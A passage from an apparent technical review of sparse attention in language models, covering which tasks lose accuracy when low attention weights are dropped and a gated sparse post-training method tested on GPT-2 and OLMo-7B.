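where $p_i$ is the attention weight of key $i$ during training. The difference between value and output appears here as it does in the formula for removing a key. The gradient $\nabla_O\mathcal L$ adds whether that difference makes the prediction better or worse, which neither the weight nor the length of the value can show.

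The comparison is between two learned selectors, so it doesn't prove that the exact highest-coverage selection would also lose to SAS. Nawrot and colleagues had said that the gap between the selection with the best coverage and the best selection for the task was unknown. Measuring it would require running the model with the exact top blocks at the same budget.

### Which tasks suffer most

Nawrot and colleagues compared six methods of sparse attention on models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. The models had learned with their original attention, and the researchers did not retrain them. The nine tasks differed in how much of the text the answer depends on and how hard the relevant parts are to find. Sparsity here is the share of query-key pairs that a method skips:

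| Type of task | Examples | Effect of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One question with the answer in one place | A question about one document among many | Little loss even at 95% |
| Several separate facts | 16 questions about different chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 80 to 90% |
| Much of the text matters, or the facts are scattered | The ten most frequent words in a list, chapters in which nobody buys anything, chains of variable assignments | Loss already at 50 to 67% with some methods |

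An average over all tasks would hide these differences. However, the methods only estimate which keys have the largest weights, so some of the losses come from choosing the wrong keys. Nawrot and colleagues left out summarization because they considered its automatic scores unreliable.

The models could skip a larger share of query-key pairs in longer texts for a similar loss. When they kept one pair in 20, the average relative loss was about 33% at 16,000 tokens and 20% at 64,000. But to hold the loss at about 20%, they still needed twice as many keys per query in the longer texts, roughly 3,200 at 64,000 tokens compared with 1,600 at 16,000.

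When attention is spread out, dropping the smaller weights is harmless only if the remaining keys are representative of the dropped ones. Keeping the largest weights can fail this condition in a counting task. Suppose a list contains one word 600 times and another 400 times, and a head attends to every occurrence. If the logits for the rarer word are 0.1 higher, the head gives 58% of its attention to the common word and 42% to the rarer one. But the 100 largest weights all belong to the rarer word, so keeping only those removes the common word from the output entirely. Keeping a random 100 occurrences would usually give shares within about five percentage points of the original.

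Sparse attention sometimes hurts retrieval more than counting. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* tested Qwen3.5-4B on inputs of about 512,000 tokens, keeping one key in 16. The model found the most common words almost as well as with full attention, but lost the most accuracy when finding one entry among many similar ones. Halving the number of keys made this retrieval even worse. The most common words may still be identifiable from part of a text, whereas missing the one relevant entry makes the answer wrong.

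*Kwai Summary Attention V2* reports the opposite ranking. At 128,000 tokens, its largest drop is in finding frequent words, where the score falls from 45.00% to 26.67%. The model also compresses the text, which could account for some of the drop. Together, the results suggest that the type of task is only a rough guide to when near-zero weights matter. How a method selects keys also matters, as does whether the selected keys are a fair sample of the rest.

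Yang and Li derived conditions under which removing the tail of near-zero weights helps retrieval and harms tasks that combine information from many tokens. However, the predicted switch from helping to harming did not appear on real tasks.

Dropping keys may do less harm in models trained with sparse attention. LongCat-Flash-Lite scored 36.5 on summarization after such training, compared with 36.4 for the version with full attention. But this model could adapt to its key selections during training, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only with full attention could lose the same keys without harm.

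### Training a model to use fewer links

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* takes this adaptation much further. The method continues the training of an existing model and pushes it to use as few links between tokens as possible. Each link from query $i$ to key $j$ has a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1, and the chance that it is open depends on the query and the key:

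$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad P(G_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i^{\top}k_j}}$$

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. The gates act after the softmax, and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a head outputs nothing when all its gates are closed.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
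| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Corresponding rise in perplexity | 2% | 4% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. In GPT-2, 0.22% is five to nine links per head in a 64-token text, depending on whether the count includes the masked half of the matrix. Most tokens therefore receive nothing from most heads. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B kept about 0.4% of its links. It found hidden sentences as reliably as a model with full attention and the same extra training (0.919 against 0.918).

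Sparsity may worsen GPT-2 and OLMo-7B more than the losses suggest, because the sparse models are compared with the original models. GPT-2 received 1.2 million further training steps on short texts. The same training without any pressure towards sparsity might have lowered its loss below 3.48.

Attention to the first token fell sharply in the sparse GPT-2. It was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from layer 5 onward (counting from 0), whereas in the original model it stayed high through the later layers. This fits the earlier results for gated attention. However, the first token can still receive softmax weight when its gate is closed, much like the learned sinks in gpt-oss. If the measurement counts only open links, it shows that heads stopped drawing information from the first token, but not that its softmax weight moved to other tokens.

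The experiment shows that a transformer can predict text almost as well with very few links. It is much weaker evidence that the original model did not need the other links, because training changed the model. The researchers compared the links left in each sparse GPT-2 head with the same number of largest weights in the original head. Only 5 to 10% matched, versus 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. If training had only removed unneeded links, most of the remaining ones should have been among the largest in the original head.

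The heads' functions changed too. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only nine to account for the same share of the sparse model's. The original apparently spread the task over many heads, and the sparse model learned to do it with fewer. On two other tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models, so some of the original organization survived.

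The paper also states that forcing a trained model to keep only a fixed number of links per query, without further training, breaks its performance. In the 2021 pruning test, BERT and RoBERTa lost little without about 80% of their weights, but they still kept roughly 90 times the share that the sparse GPT-2 kept. The original models may well have been able to do without many of their weights, but not 99.8% of them. To find out how many, researchers could remove links from the unchanged GPT-2 step by step and compare its loss with that of the retrained model at each level of sparsity.
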